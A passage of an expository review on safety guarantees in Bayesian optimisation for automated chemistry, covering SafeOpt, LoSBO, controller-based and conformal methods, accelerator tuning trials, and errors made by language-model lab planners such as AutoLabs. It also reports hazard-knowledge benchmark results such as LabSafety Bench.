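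Expanding the safe set matters because a planner may have to run poor settings before it can reach a better one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler planner that always ran the highest-scoring setting in the safe set. On 100 randomly generated functions, the simpler planner did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it never ran a poor setting at the edge of the safe set that would have let it expand the set into a better region.

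The original SafeOpt uses the same quantity to measure both the result and its safety. This is reasonable for recommending films, one of the tests in the paper, where an "unsafe" choice is a film that the user rates below a threshold. It makes little sense for chemistry, where a reaction with an excellent yield can still burst the vessel. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to several safety measures separate from the result. A chemist could use one for temperature and another for pressure, and the software would certify a setting only if it met both limits.

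### What the guarantee says

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every run in a campaign stays above the threshold and the search eventually comes close to the best setting it can safely reach. If the user sets δ to 0.05, the chance that at least one run falls below the threshold is at most 5%, however long the campaign lasts.

The proof requires the starting settings to be safe, the measurement noise to have a known bound, and *L* to be at least as large as the steepest true slope. The true curve must also fit the Gaussian process's kernel. The theory expresses this fit as a single number, which limits how irregular the curve can be and is used to calculate β.

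In practice, most users set β to 2 or 3 instead of calculating it. Stenger and colleagues note that this often invalidates the guarantee, though it may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. A fixed β roughly limits the chance of failure in each run, not in the whole campaign. With β at 2, a margin of two standard deviations, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold has about a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold, even if the model is right. If a campaign made 30 such runs with independent errors, the chance of at least one crossing would be about 50%. This is a pessimistic case because most runs should be farther from the threshold.

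The guarantee also covers only settings that SafeOpt can reach from its starting points. If the best conditions lie beyond a wide band of unsafe ones, the method will never certify them as safe. Changing the solvent causes a similar problem, because the rule relies on a distance between settings and there is no obvious distance between water and chloroform. Unless a chemist can define a meaningful distance, each solvent needs its own safe starting point.

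### When the certified setting is not safe

Suppose the planner chooses the temperature of the bath around a reactor. The safety measure is the margin, which is how many kelvin the mixture is below its temperature limit, and the threshold is zero. The chemist estimates that each 1 K increase in bath temperature shrinks the margin by at most 3 K, so *L* is 3.

The first run, at 40 °C, gives a lower bound of 30 K. Dividing 30 by 3 gives 10, so the rule certifies settings up to 50 °C. The planner then runs the experiment at 50 °C and obtains a lower bound of 12 K, so the rule certifies another 4 degrees, up to 54 °C. The last column shows what a more cautious estimate would have allowed.

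| Bath temperature | Lower bound on the margin | Certified up to, with *L* = 3 | Certified up to, with *L* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C | 30 K | 50 °C | 45 °C |
| 50 °C | 12 K | 54 °C | 52 °C |

If the true slope above 50 °C is 6 K per degree, the margin can fall by 24 K between 50 and 54 °C. The margin at 50 °C is 12 K, so the run at 54 °C can exceed the limit by 12 K even though the software followed its rule.

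The planner could not have detected the danger from the data. Between 40 and 50 °C, the lower bound fell by 18 K, or 1.8 K per degree, so an *L* of 3 seemed to leave ample margin. A chemist who checked the estimate against the first two runs would probably have kept it.

Reactions near runaway steepen in just this way, as the heat balance given earlier shows. Suppose that heat production doubles for every 10 K, and that fresh reactant flows in fast enough to keep the concentration constant. If the mixture settles at a temperature *D* kelvin hotter than the bath, warming the bath by one degree warms the mixture by

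1 / (1 − 0.069 × *D*) kelvin

where 0.069 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 10. When the mixture is 5 K hotter than the bath, each extra degree in the bath adds 1.5 K to the mixture. At a difference of 10 K it adds 3.3 K, at 12 K it adds 5.9 K, and at 14 K it adds about 34 K. At 14.4 K the formula has no finite answer, because the reaction now speeds up with temperature as fast as the cooling does.

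A mixture that settles at 60 °C in a bath at 50 °C would, by the same equations, settle at about 43 °C in a bath at 40 °C. Between these two runs, its temperature rises by an average of only 1.7 K per degree of bath temperature, close to the figure in the worked case. But above a bath temperature of about 50.9 °C, the mixture has no steady temperature and heats itself until the reactant runs low. A planner with *L* set to 3 would have certified a bath at 54 °C, more than 3 degrees past that point. With *L* set to 6, it would still have certified 52 °C.

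In a real reactor the reactant eventually runs low, so the slope is finite, but it can still be enormous over a fraction of a degree. An *L* large enough to cover that slope would make the certified steps so small that the search would hardly move.

Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that a wrong *L* leads to either excessive caution or unsafe runs. In their experiments, they left *L* out and certified as safe any setting whose lower bound was above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) had already used this version to tune the flight controller of a small drone, which was the first time SafeOpt had been used to tune a controller.

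Even without *L*, the method depends on an assumption about slopes, because the kernel's length scale and expected range of values determine how quickly the modelled curve can change. The usual kernels apply the same length scale everywhere, so if the curve is gentle at low temperatures, the model predicts with high confidence that the next stretch will be gentle too. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the length scale and range before the experiments began, because refitting them as data accumulate can produce bounds that no longer contain the true curve. A laboratory therefore has to choose these values from prior knowledge, which it lacks for a new reaction.

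Another approach relies only on *L* and a bound on the measurement noise, so its safety does not depend on the kernel. Stenger and colleagues suggest estimating *L* from a simulation or a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the outcome responds to small changes in each setting. For a reaction, a chemist could estimate *L* from calorimetry and the heat balance above. If that calculation is reliable, though, the chemist may be able to write a known constraint instead, which needs no exploration near the limit.

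### Letting a controller hold the limit

The curve in the worked case is steep partly because the planner chooses the bath temperature and the mixture temperature follows from it. A laboratory can instead have the planner choose a target temperature for the mixture, while a feedback controller measures the mixture continuously and warms or cools the bath to keep it at that target. If the limit is 73 °C, the laboratory can restrict targets to, say, 60 °C or below. This replaces the unknown constraint on bath temperature, which the planner would have to learn, with a simple range that software can check in advance.

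*ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. Each quantity that has a limit gets its own controller and its own adjustable input, such as a heater or a feed pump. The planner then runs ordinary Bayesian optimisation over the controllers' targets and any remaining inputs. It waits for the process to settle before using a result, because measurements taken during a change don't represent the new conditions.

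The test case was a simulated Williams–Otto reactor, a standard benchmark in which two raw materials, A and B, form useful products and an unwanted by-product, G. The mixture could contain at most 12% A and 8% G by mass. The planner could choose targets only within these limits, between 7% and 12% for A and between 7% and 8% for G. One controller adjusted the reactor temperature to hold G at its target, and another adjusted the feed of B to hold A at its target.

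Krishnamoorthy proves that the method never violates a limit once the process has settled, whichever acquisition function the planner uses and however poor its Gaussian process is. The proof assumes "perfect control", meaning that every controller eventually reaches its target. If the target is within the limit, the settled process is therefore within it too. The guarantee depends on a controller that engineers can test rather than on a statistical model of an unfamiliar reaction.

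The process can exceed a limit before it has settled. Ten hours into the simulation, the feed of A nearly doubled, and the amount of A in the mixture exceeded its limit until the controller brought it back down. Briefly exceeding a purity limit produces some substandard product, but briefly exceeding a pressure limit could burst the vessel. A laboratory that uses the method for a physical hazard needs to know how far the quantity can overshoot, and set the highest target at least that far below the limit.

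A controller also needs enough cooling. Near runaway, it has to remove heat faster as the mixture warms, and it cannot hold its target if the coolant is already at its coldest or the sensor responds too slowly. In some experiments, a controller has nothing to adjust. For example, there may be no way to quickly lower the pressure in a sealed vial once it is in a heating block. Krishnamoorthy accepts that the result does not extend to systems where such controllers cannot be built.

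When a laboratory can use either approach, the choice depends on which approach's assumption it can check. In earlier work on the same simulated reactor, Krishnamoorthy and a co-author found that ordinary constrained optimisation often chose targets well beyond the limits and stayed there until the next update. Safe optimisation avoided this but needed a separate, carefully calibrated model for every limit. A laboratory can test a controller with water or a harmless reaction before the campaign starts, but that test won't show how well the controller handles a reaction that releases much more heat.

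### How much engineers use these methods

Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 studies that used Bayesian optimisation to tune controllers or robots on real hardware. Of these, 57 used the basic method with no extensions. Sixteen used safe exploration, ten used constrained optimisation with unknown limits, and five handled crashed experiments. A study could count in more than one of these groups.

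Safe exploration has therefore moved well beyond theory, but there is little evidence on its use in chemistry. The review covers controllers and robots, and none of the 11 studies it lists under industrial and process control involves a chemical reactor. Most of the hardware studies tuned fewer than ten parameters, similar to the eight variables in the RoboChem-Flex campaign, but a drone's behaviour may change more smoothly with its settings than a reaction's does near runaway.

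According to Stenger and colleagues, most safe methods on real hardware still depend on values of β and kernel settings that people fix beforehand. They call for researchers to demonstrate how to determine those values before optimisation starts, in work beyond small laboratory set-ups. They also want researchers to agree on what "safe" means, since the word covers both mathematical guarantees and exploration that is only cautious. A chemist choosing software labelled "safe Bayesian optimisation" should check which of these it offers and where its slope assumption comes from.

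## How safety guarantees have held up in tests and on real machines

SafeOpt, the method introduced in the previous section, lets the user choose a probability, such as 95%, that no experiment in the whole campaign will cross the safety limit. This guarantee holds only under four conditions. The campaign must start from safe settings, the model's bounds must contain the true curve of the safety measure, and that curve must be no steeper or more irregular than the user assumed. The equipment also must not drift, so that a setting that was safe on Monday is still safe on Friday.

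*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) treats the true curve as fixed, so the 95% safety guarantee accounts only for noise in the measurements. If a chemist assumes the curve is less steep than it is, the guarantee no longer limits the chance of a violation.

Nearly all tests assume a safe starting point, so they provide little evidence about that assumption. Fiedler's simulations picked a start from a region already known to be safe, and operators of real machines usually have settings that have worked before. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) lists a known safe set among the usual requirements. A chemist who finds a safe starting point by running a mild mixture by hand should use the same equipment as the automated experiments, because vessels lose heat at different rates.

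### The two-standard-deviation shortcut

SafeOpt's bounds lie β standard deviations above and below the model's prediction. To keep the guarantee, the software has to calculate β, and the formula that Fiedler's group recommends has this form:

β = *B* + noise term

*B* is an upper bound on the norm of the safety curve, and the norm is larger for taller and more irregular curves. The noise term is always positive and grows as the user demands a smaller chance of failure. The test curves in the paper had a norm of 10, so the calculated bounds were more than ten standard deviations wide on each side. With bounds that wide, the software may be unable to certify anything beyond the starting point. The software also needs a value for *B*, which nobody knows for a real system.

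This is why the shortcut in the previous section sets β to a fixed value of 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier version of SafeOpt that used a calculated β, though they acknowledged that the shortcut has worked well in several applications.

Bounds of two standard deviations cover one setting at a time, but the safety guarantee needs them to hold at every setting for the whole campaign. Fiedler's group generated 100 random curves, drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each, and checked whether the entire curve lay within the bounds. On average, part of the curve fell outside them in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This count varied widely between curves, with a standard deviation of 3,882, which suggests that the bounds almost always held for some curves and usually failed for others.

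A curve can stray outside the bounds at a point where this does no harm, so the group also tested the planners themselves. It ran each planner 10,000 times on each of 100 curves, with 20 experiments per run, and gave every planner a correct limit on the curve's slope.

| Method | Runs that broke the limit, average | Runs that broke the limit, worst curve | Runs that never got started | Final result, % of best possible |
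|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5 |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, *B* = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7 |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.9 |

SafeOpt with β set to 2 broke the safety limit in about one run in 25 on average across 100 curves, and in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst curve. The average is a fairer summary of the shortcut of setting β to 2, but a chemist has one reaction to optimise and can't tell beforehand whether it resembles the worst curve.

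Real-β-SafeOpt is the same algorithm with β calculated from the formula. With the correct *B*, it never broke the limit, but almost a third of its runs never got started. With *B* at a quarter of the true value, it broke the limit in 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst curve, although the user asked for a failure probability of at most 1%. The average failure rate over all curves was 0.86%, which would have looked acceptable.

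A laboratory has no practical way to find *B*. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical expressions for the norm and found none that could be used to calculate it from realistic knowledge of a system. A chemist might know the heat of reaction and the highest pressure a vial can reach, but neither gives *B*. Guessing high doesn't help much either, because nobody can tell whether a guess is high without some idea of the true value.

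The calculated β also assumes that the kernel is right. When the group gave the model a length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt broke the limit in roughly a tenth of its runs. (The paper reports 12.57% of all runs and 943 of 10,000 for the worst curve. These can't both be correct, since an average can't exceed the worst case.)

### A guarantee that needs only a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler's group proposed LoSBO to avoid *B* altogether. It certifies an untried setting if there is a setting it has already run for which

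measured value − *E* − *L* × distance ≥ threshold

*E* is the largest possible measurement error, and *L* is the same slope limit as in SafeOpt. The Gaussian process is still used to choose among the certified settings, but not to certify them, so a badly fitted model can waste experiments without making them dangerous. If *L* and *E* are correct and the start is safe, no run ever crosses the safety limit, whereas SafeOpt's guarantee is only probabilistic.

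The group set *E* to twice the actual noise limit in its tests. The method is still safe with *E* at the actual limit, but a barely safe setting could then produce a reading on the wrong side of the threshold and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. The group leaves the choice between the two values to the user.

LoSBO had no violations in a million runs, hardly ever failed to start, and gave the best final results. But the group had calculated *L* from each finished curve and added 10%, which no laboratory can do with a new reaction. The runs confirm that the method works when *L* is right, but they didn't test whether a chemist can find *L*.

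A slope at least has a physical meaning. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* compares it to the sensitivity of a system, which engineers are used to estimating. But they can't rely on trial runs to estimate it, because those runs would already have to be safe. Mild runs can also give too low an estimate. In the reactor from the previous section, the slope close to runaway would be more than 20 times the slope measured under mild conditions.

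The noise limit is easier to find because manufacturers state the accuracy of their sensors, but that figure only holds while the sensor is working. A thermocouple that slips out of the mixture might read 30 K too low, and LoSBO would then certify hotter settings as safe based on the false reading.

Most of these tests used a single variable. SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three variables. Fiedler's group also developed a version of LoSBO that needs no grid and tested it on artificial problems with up to ten variables, again calculating *L* from the function itself.

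### Safe optimisation on a proton accelerator

Some of the most detailed evidence from real hardware comes from *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2022), which describes tuning the High Intensity Proton Accelerator (HIPA) at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The accelerator's beam carries about 1.3 megawatts, and stray protons can damage the machine, so interlocks stop the beam when any of a large number of signals crosses its limit. The planner adjusted the strengths of focusing magnets to reduce a weighted total of about 60 beam-loss readings while keeping 224 signals within their limits.

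The planner used LineBO, which takes a few measurements near the best setting found so far, works out which direction improves the result, and then searches along a line in that direction. Searching one line at a time makes it practical to tune many magnets. In the variant that Kirschner's group preferred, a step limit also keeps each new setting close to the current best one.

The group compared safe versions of LineBO with a version that ignored the constraints and with Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES, two standard search methods that have no model of safety. The group began at low beam intensity, where there was more room below the limits.

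| Beam intensity | Magnets tuned | Method | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | Nelder–Mead | Interlock at step 12 |
| Low | 5 | LineBO without constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| Low | 5 | CMA-ES | Crossed a limit at step 12, without an interlock |
| Low | 5 | Safe LineBO variants | No interlock |
| Full | 16 | CMA-ES | Interlock, ending the run after 50 steps |
| Full | 16 | Safe LineBO, one magnet at a time | Interlock, ending the run after 110 steps |
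| Full | 16 | Safe LineBO, preferred variant | Two complete runs, no interlock |

At low intensity, the safe methods reduced the losses about as far as CMA-ES did, and the preferred variant was the fastest.

The full-intensity results are harder to interpret. These runs used an earlier configuration with no safety margin, and the software merged the 224 signals into one constraint by using the signal closest to its limit. Kirschner and colleagues suspect that the merged signal was too jagged for the model to fit well, or that a noisy monitor was already close to its limit. They recommend a larger margin and a shorter length scale. The advice is sensible, but the two successful runs used the same configuration, so the missing margin can't by itself explain why one safe variant tripped an interlock and the other did not.

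Two clean runs are also weak evidence. Even if the preferred variant tripped an interlock in three out of four campaigns, it would complete two in a row without a trip about 6% of the time. The full-intensity runs started close to the best settings, because the group did not want to put the machine in a dangerous state by detuning it first.

Kirschner's group tried the same approach on SwissFEL, an X-ray laser at the institute, with 16 loss monitors combined into one constraint. The group observed no losses during the optimisation, so the trial showed that the method could tune a second machine, but not whether its safety model would have kept the beam away from a real limit.

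### The step limit, the margin and the visual check

The step limit allowed a move of at most 0.1 from the best setting so far, on a scale where each magnet's full permitted range is 1. Its main purpose was to protect the machine's feedback systems, which steady the beam and may not keep up with abrupt changes. Without the limit, the optimisation also took about 1.5 times as long, because the beam needed longer to settle after each large move. Small steps also keep the planner near settings it has measured, where its predictions are usually better. But they can cause the search to settle on a good setting and never reach a better one farther away.

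The safety margin required the model's pessimistic estimate of each signal to be at least 10% below the limit. The margin matters because the model predicts a signal's average level, but a single noisy reading can trip an interlock. When a signal had both a warning level and an interlock level, the group used the warning level as the limit, so some methods could cross a limit at low intensity without stopping the beam.

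The visual check takes place after the first measurement. The software plots which values of each parameter its model now classifies as safe, and someone who knows the machine judges whether the plot is believable. If the safe region looks too wide, the expert can shorten the length scale or narrow the permitted range. In an example from Kirschner's group, the length scale was too long, so the model classified a wide region as safe from one measurement, and the planner then ran an unsafe setting inside it. The group also watched similar plots during the search and found them extremely valuable.

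The visual check may be the hardest of these for a chemist to copy. Accelerator operators have adjusted the same magnets for years and know roughly how far they can turn them. For a reaction nobody has run before, an expert would have to judge the plot from similar reactions or from calorimetry. Kirschner and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on prior knowledge and warn that no method can guarantee safety if the system behaves unexpectedly.

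Accelerator laboratories have continued to use optimisers on live machines. *Implementation and Deployment of an Injection Tuning Tool Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025) describes a tool at the SuperKEKB collider in Japan that must keep stray radiation below the level at which the machine aborts the beam. At TRIUMF in Vancouver, Hassan, Shelbaya and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Accelerator Tuning via Model-Coupled Optics and Bayesian Steering*, used a physics model to set the focusing and left only the steering to the optimiser. This reduced the number of steps by a factor of four to six in three case studies. Their safeguards included fixed limits on each device, limits on how fast a setting could change, and interlocks. They note that such safeguards are easier to enforce when the optimiser controls fewer parameters.

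Comparable trials of safe optimisation on chemical reactors are hard to find.

### Equipment that changes during a campaign

Most accelerators violate the assumption that the equipment stays the same. *Bayesian Optimization Algorithms for Accelerator Physics* (Roussel, Edelen and colleagues, 2024) reports that accelerators change on timescales from less than a millisecond to hours, as materials age and temperature and humidity vary. Operators don't measure every cause of drift, so they can't always correct for it. HIPA runs feedback systems continuously to hold the beam steady.

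Drift also makes it unclear how long old data remain useful. *Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization and Extremum Seeking for Drift-Tube Linac Tuning at LANSCE* (2026) describes tests on a live accelerator at Los Alamos using data from the previous week, month and three months. The researchers also imposed very small fixed steps of 0.05 degrees in phase and 0.02% in amplitude. A fixed step limit doesn't depend on the model or its data, so it still holds after the machine has drifted. Because many small steps can add up to a large change, the researchers also limited the total range to 1 degree and 0.25%.

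Reactors also drift as catalysts lose activity, lamps dim, stock solutions absorb water, and deposits build up on reactor walls. In the reactor from the previous section, a bath at 50 °C kept the mixture at 60 °C. According to the same heat balance, if a deposit reduced heat transfer through the wall by about 6%, the mixture would no longer have a steady temperature at that setting and would heat itself until the reactant ran low. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set, so it would still treat 50 °C as safe.

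Occasionally repeating a mild reference experiment might not reveal the problem. With the bath at 40 °C, the same deposit would warm the mixture by only about a quarter of a degree, which is easy to mistake for noise. A chemist would learn more by measuring the heat transfer directly, for example by heating plain solvent in the reactor and timing its cooling.

### Methods that tolerate some violations

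If nobody can verify the assumptions behind a safety guarantee, another option is to offer a weaker one. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) describes SAFE-BOCP, a method that needs no assumption about the shape of the safety curve. The user chooses what share of experiments may break the safety limit, and this share can be small but not zero.

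The software keeps a running score of how its violations compare with that target. Every violation raises the score and widens the model's bounds, which shrinks the safe set, while every safe run lowers the score a little. If the score gets high enough, β becomes infinite and the planner falls back on the settings that people certified at the start. The guarantee holds for any curve because this fallback is always available. A second version, for noisy measurements, counts borderline readings as violations and meets the target with a chosen probability.

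Zhang and colleagues tested this version on a simulated flow reactor, in campaigns of 50 experiments that varied the acidity and the temperature, from 140 to 200 °C. It met its target at every noise level they tried. SafeOpt, with a guessed value for the norm, met the target only when the measurements were noisy enough, because the noise made it more conservative. An experiment counted as unsafe if its selectivity, a measure of how cleanly the reaction makes its product, was lower than its yield, so the safety limit did not represent a hazard such as heat, pressure or toxic gas.

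SAFE-BOCP chooses experiments more conservatively after a violation, so the laboratory must be able to withstand that violation. A target violation rate of 10% allows five violations in a campaign of 50 experiments. That might be acceptable if a violation means an impure product, but not if it means a burst vial.

Violations also occur with methods that are called "safe" and aim to prevent all of them. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) cites a reduction of about 80% in violations when researchers applied safe Bayesian optimisation to isotope separation. The result comes from *Efficient Tuning of an Isotope Separation Online System Through Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), from the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre and the University of Antwerp. The researchers tuned a computer model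 of the facility because it was not yet operating. The reduction is relative to two other forms of safe optimisation, not to an ordinary planner.

In this case, operators would know only whether the beam had arrived or had hit something on the way, so they would get no warning as it approached the wall. The new method used a simulation to estimate how close each successful beam had come to the wall. In runs of 80 experiments, it broke a limit a median of 2 times, compared with 10 and 11.5 for the methods without the simulation. Only 16% of its runs had no violations.

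These figures come from tests in which the simulation matched the facility exactly. When the researchers made the simulated beam differ enough from the "real" one, the median rose to 10 violations, about the same as for the other methods, and the worst quarter of runs had at least 21. A reaction simulation could help a chemist in the same way, but the chemist would need to check it against measurements first.

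### Whether the probability applies to an experiment or a campaign

A safety probability is only interpretable if the reader knows what it measures. Under SafeOpt's guarantee, 5% would mean a 5% chance of even one violation in a campaign of 1,000 experiments. SAFE-BOCP's 5% would instead allow 5% of those experiments to break the limit, or 50 violations.

If each experiment has the same chance *p* of a violation, and the experiments are independent, the chance of at least one violation in *n* experiments is

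1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per experiment | At least one violation in 35 experiments | At least one violation in 1,000 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% | 63% |
| 0.005% | 0.2% | 5% |

A 0.1% chance of a safety violation per experiment is tolerable for a short campaign like the 35 runs on RoboChem-Flex, but over 1,000 experiments at least one violation becomes more likely than not. To keep the chance for the whole 1,000-experiment campaign at 5%, the chance per experiment would have to be about 1 in 19,500. Zhang and colleagues use the same conversion from a campaign limit to a per-experiment limit in SAFE-BOCP to decide how cautiously to treat each noisy reading.

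Wakabayashi and Otsuka suggest setting a minimum chance of success when failed experiments would be expensive, unsafe or hard to recover from. This minimum also applies to each experiment separately, so even a 99% minimum could leave a 30% chance of at least one failure across a series of experiments, as in the first row of the table.

In practice, violations are often not independent. If the length scale is wrong, one campaign may have several violations while most others have none. The chance that a campaign has at least one is then lower than the chance in the table, but the expected number is the same. At a rate of 0.1% per experiment, a laboratory would still average one violation per 1,000 experiments.

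Even when a guarantee covers a whole campaign, the risk accumulates across campaigns. A laboratory that runs 20 independent campaigns, each with a 5% chance of a violation, has a 64% chance of at least one violation.

### What a chemist can rely on

At HIPA, a wrong prediction stopped the beam and took up the operators' time. The interlocks worked independently of the planner, so the group could discover, without damaging the machine, that one of its safe variants was not safe enough. The trials are therefore good evidence that safe optimisation can reduce how often the protective equipment has to act. They provide little evidence of what would happen without that equipment, and the simulations can't provide it either, because simulated violations cause no real harm.

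A chemist can copy this arrangement by setting the planner's limit well below the level that causes harm. Suppose a vial bursts at 10 bar and a separate device reliably stops the run and releases the pressure at 6 bar. The planner could then work with a limit of 4 bar. A method that occasionally went slightly over 4 bar might be acceptable, because that would be like reaching a warning level at HIPA. The chemist would still have to check that the pressure can't rise from 4 to 10 bar faster than the device can respond.

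Chemistry experiments can also start at low intensity, with small amounts of dilute material. Each increase in concentration or scale then needs its own worst-case calculation.

If the first violation could detonate a solid or release a lethal amount of gas near people, none of these results justifies letting a planner search for the limit, whatever value of β it uses. The laboratory can forbid those experiment settings in advance, or it can reduce the quantity and separate people from the equipment until the worst outcome would damage only the apparatus.

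## Experiments proposed by language models

A laboratory can forbid hazardous settings in advance only if it knows what the planner can propose. An optimiser like RoboBrains chooses eight values, and a chemist can limit each one. A language model can write a whole procedure, including the chemicals, their amounts, the order of mixing and what the equipment should do with them. It can also include a reagent that nobody anticipated when writing the limits.

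### Proposals without natural edges

According to *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026), nobody can list all the variables that matter in most practical chemistry, let alone their possible values. Even the possibilities that chemists can list multiply very quickly. In one case the review cites, one type of reaction and a few hundred molecular building blocks give tens of thousands of possibilities, while five types of reaction give about 10²², far too many for a list of permitted experiments.

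The review recommends flexible models, such as language models, for problems where the important factors are too obscure to write down as constraints. That makes sense for prediction but is awkward for safety, because a laboratory would then use language models mainly for experiments whose limits are hard to write down.

A limit on a procedure must also account for the combined effect of its steps. The hypothetical vial reaction used earlier had the rule *T* + 111*c* ≤ 120, with *T* in °C and *c* in mol/L. Suppose a language model proposes warming the solvent to 60 °C, adding enough reactant for 0.3 mol/L, waiting five minutes, and then adding the same amount again. Each addition on its own gives 60 + 33 = 93 and passes. But if little of the first portion has reacted when the second is added, the vial holds nearly 0.6 mol/L and the sum is about 127, which exceeds the limit.

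To catch this, software has to track each vial's contents and temperature after every step. That record would also show when DIC and Oxyma are together in DMF, even if the procedure added them ten steps apart. It has to include equipment commands too, because capping a vial before heating it can turn a boiling solvent into a pressure hazard.

### How the text reaches the equipment

In 2023, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware in a system called Coscientist. Its planner broke a synthesis goal into tasks, looked up the hardware documentation, and sent commands to liquid handlers and cloud laboratories, according to *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026).

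*LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023) describes a simpler setup from the same year. GPT-4 wrote a script for a pipetting robot, a simulator ran the script, and any error message went back to GPT-4 for correction, up to five times. A script counted as valid once the simulator raised no error. This tests whether the robot can run the script, but a script that told the robot to mix two incompatible liquids could presumably still pass. *Safe-SDL* calls this difference between a well-formed command and a safe one the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap".

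AutoLabs, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, divides the work among several language model agents. A chemist describes an experiment in ordinary language to a supervisor agent, which can call on five others to clear up ambiguities, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, work out the heating and stirring, and write the final list of steps. Another agent checks the list. Conventional code then does most of the conversion into an instruction file for the robot, a liquid handler called Big Kahuna, and a person verifies the steps before anything runs.

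Panapitiya's group used conventional code for the last stage because language models can still get such files wrong after several revisions. The limits on the experiment, however, are written in the prompt, the text that instructs the model. They cover vial sizes, parameter limits and good practice such as capping volatile solvents. The group acknowledges that the model may not follow them, particularly in long conversations or unusual cases. In the tests, some versions kept splitting water additions into several steps, although instructions in both the prompt and the self-check prohibited this. Extra water steps are harmless if the total is right, but the model could also fail to follow a maximum temperature written in the same prompt.

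### What AutoLabs got wrong

Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, ten times each, and compared the results with procedures written by experts. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026. o3-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

The F1 score measures whether the procedure has the right steps. It combines the share of generated steps that belong in the procedure with the share of required steps that appear, and a perfect procedure scores 1. A second score is the typical error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, divided by the range of the correct amounts. The best version for steps had an average F1 of about 0.87, and the best version for amounts had an error of about 0.03. Reasoning mattered most for the amounts. In one synthesis,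 a single agent had an average error of 0.25 without reasoning and 0.10 with it.

These scores don't separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. If the system leaves out three steps of a 21-step procedure and adds three unnecessary ones, the F1 is 0.86 whether the missing steps were for stirring or for cooling. The system left out the final cooling to 25 °C about half the time when the description of the experiment didn't mention it, but almost never when the description asked for it. One experiment heats mixtures to 80 °C, and some of them contain methanol, which boils at 65 °C. If the vials holding those methanol mixtures were capped, a missing cooling step could leave them hot and under pressure when someone came to collect them.

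In another mistake, the versions without reasoning treated an additive as pure when it was available only as a 1% solution. A robot following such a procedure would add about a hundredth of the intended amount. The opposite mistake, treating a concentrated stock as a dilute one, would add far too much.

The group tried two kinds of self-check. The guided kind runs seven separate checks, on things such as units, waiting times and plate layout, and it improved the steps. The unguided kind gives a reasoning model the whole conversation and asks it to find any mistake, up to five times. This cut the errors in amounts by 37% for the simplest version and by more than half for the others, but it also introduced some of the unnecessary water steps. One guided check covers whether the solvents suit the reaction, but none specifically covers heat, pressure or toxic gas, so the improvements are weak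 evidence about physical danger.

An expert engineer who worked with the system improved most of the procedures but overlooked some missing stirring and capping instructions. The group ran only the first two experiments on the real robot, and both were solution preparations with no synthesis.

### Tests of hazard knowledge

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure more directly what language models can tell a chemist about danger. For *LabSafety Bench*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) wrote 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 with an image, and 404 laboratory scenarios with open questions. For each scenario, a model has to list the hazards or predict the consequences of a particular unsafe action. They tested 19 models, the newest from early 2025.

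| Type of question | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | 86.55% | GPT-4o |
| Multiple choice, with image | 84.96% | GPT-4o |
| Predicting consequences | 85.85% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Identifying hazards | 67.85% | GPT-4o-mini |

In the multiple-choice questions, even the best models were weaker on radiation, physical hazards, electricity and equipment use. In the scenarios, models did worst on chemistry, cryogenic liquids and general laboratory safety. They averaged about 70% on naming common hazards but only about 53% on identifying what could go wrong during handling. In a scenario where students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned the risk of fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour.

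GPT-4o-mini ranked first at identifying hazards partly because it wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the expected answers. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards per answer, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. Adding retrieved safety documents to the prompt to fill gaps in knowledge lowered the accuracy of most models, including the strongest. Zhou's group suspects that the extra text distracted the models from details of the scenario.

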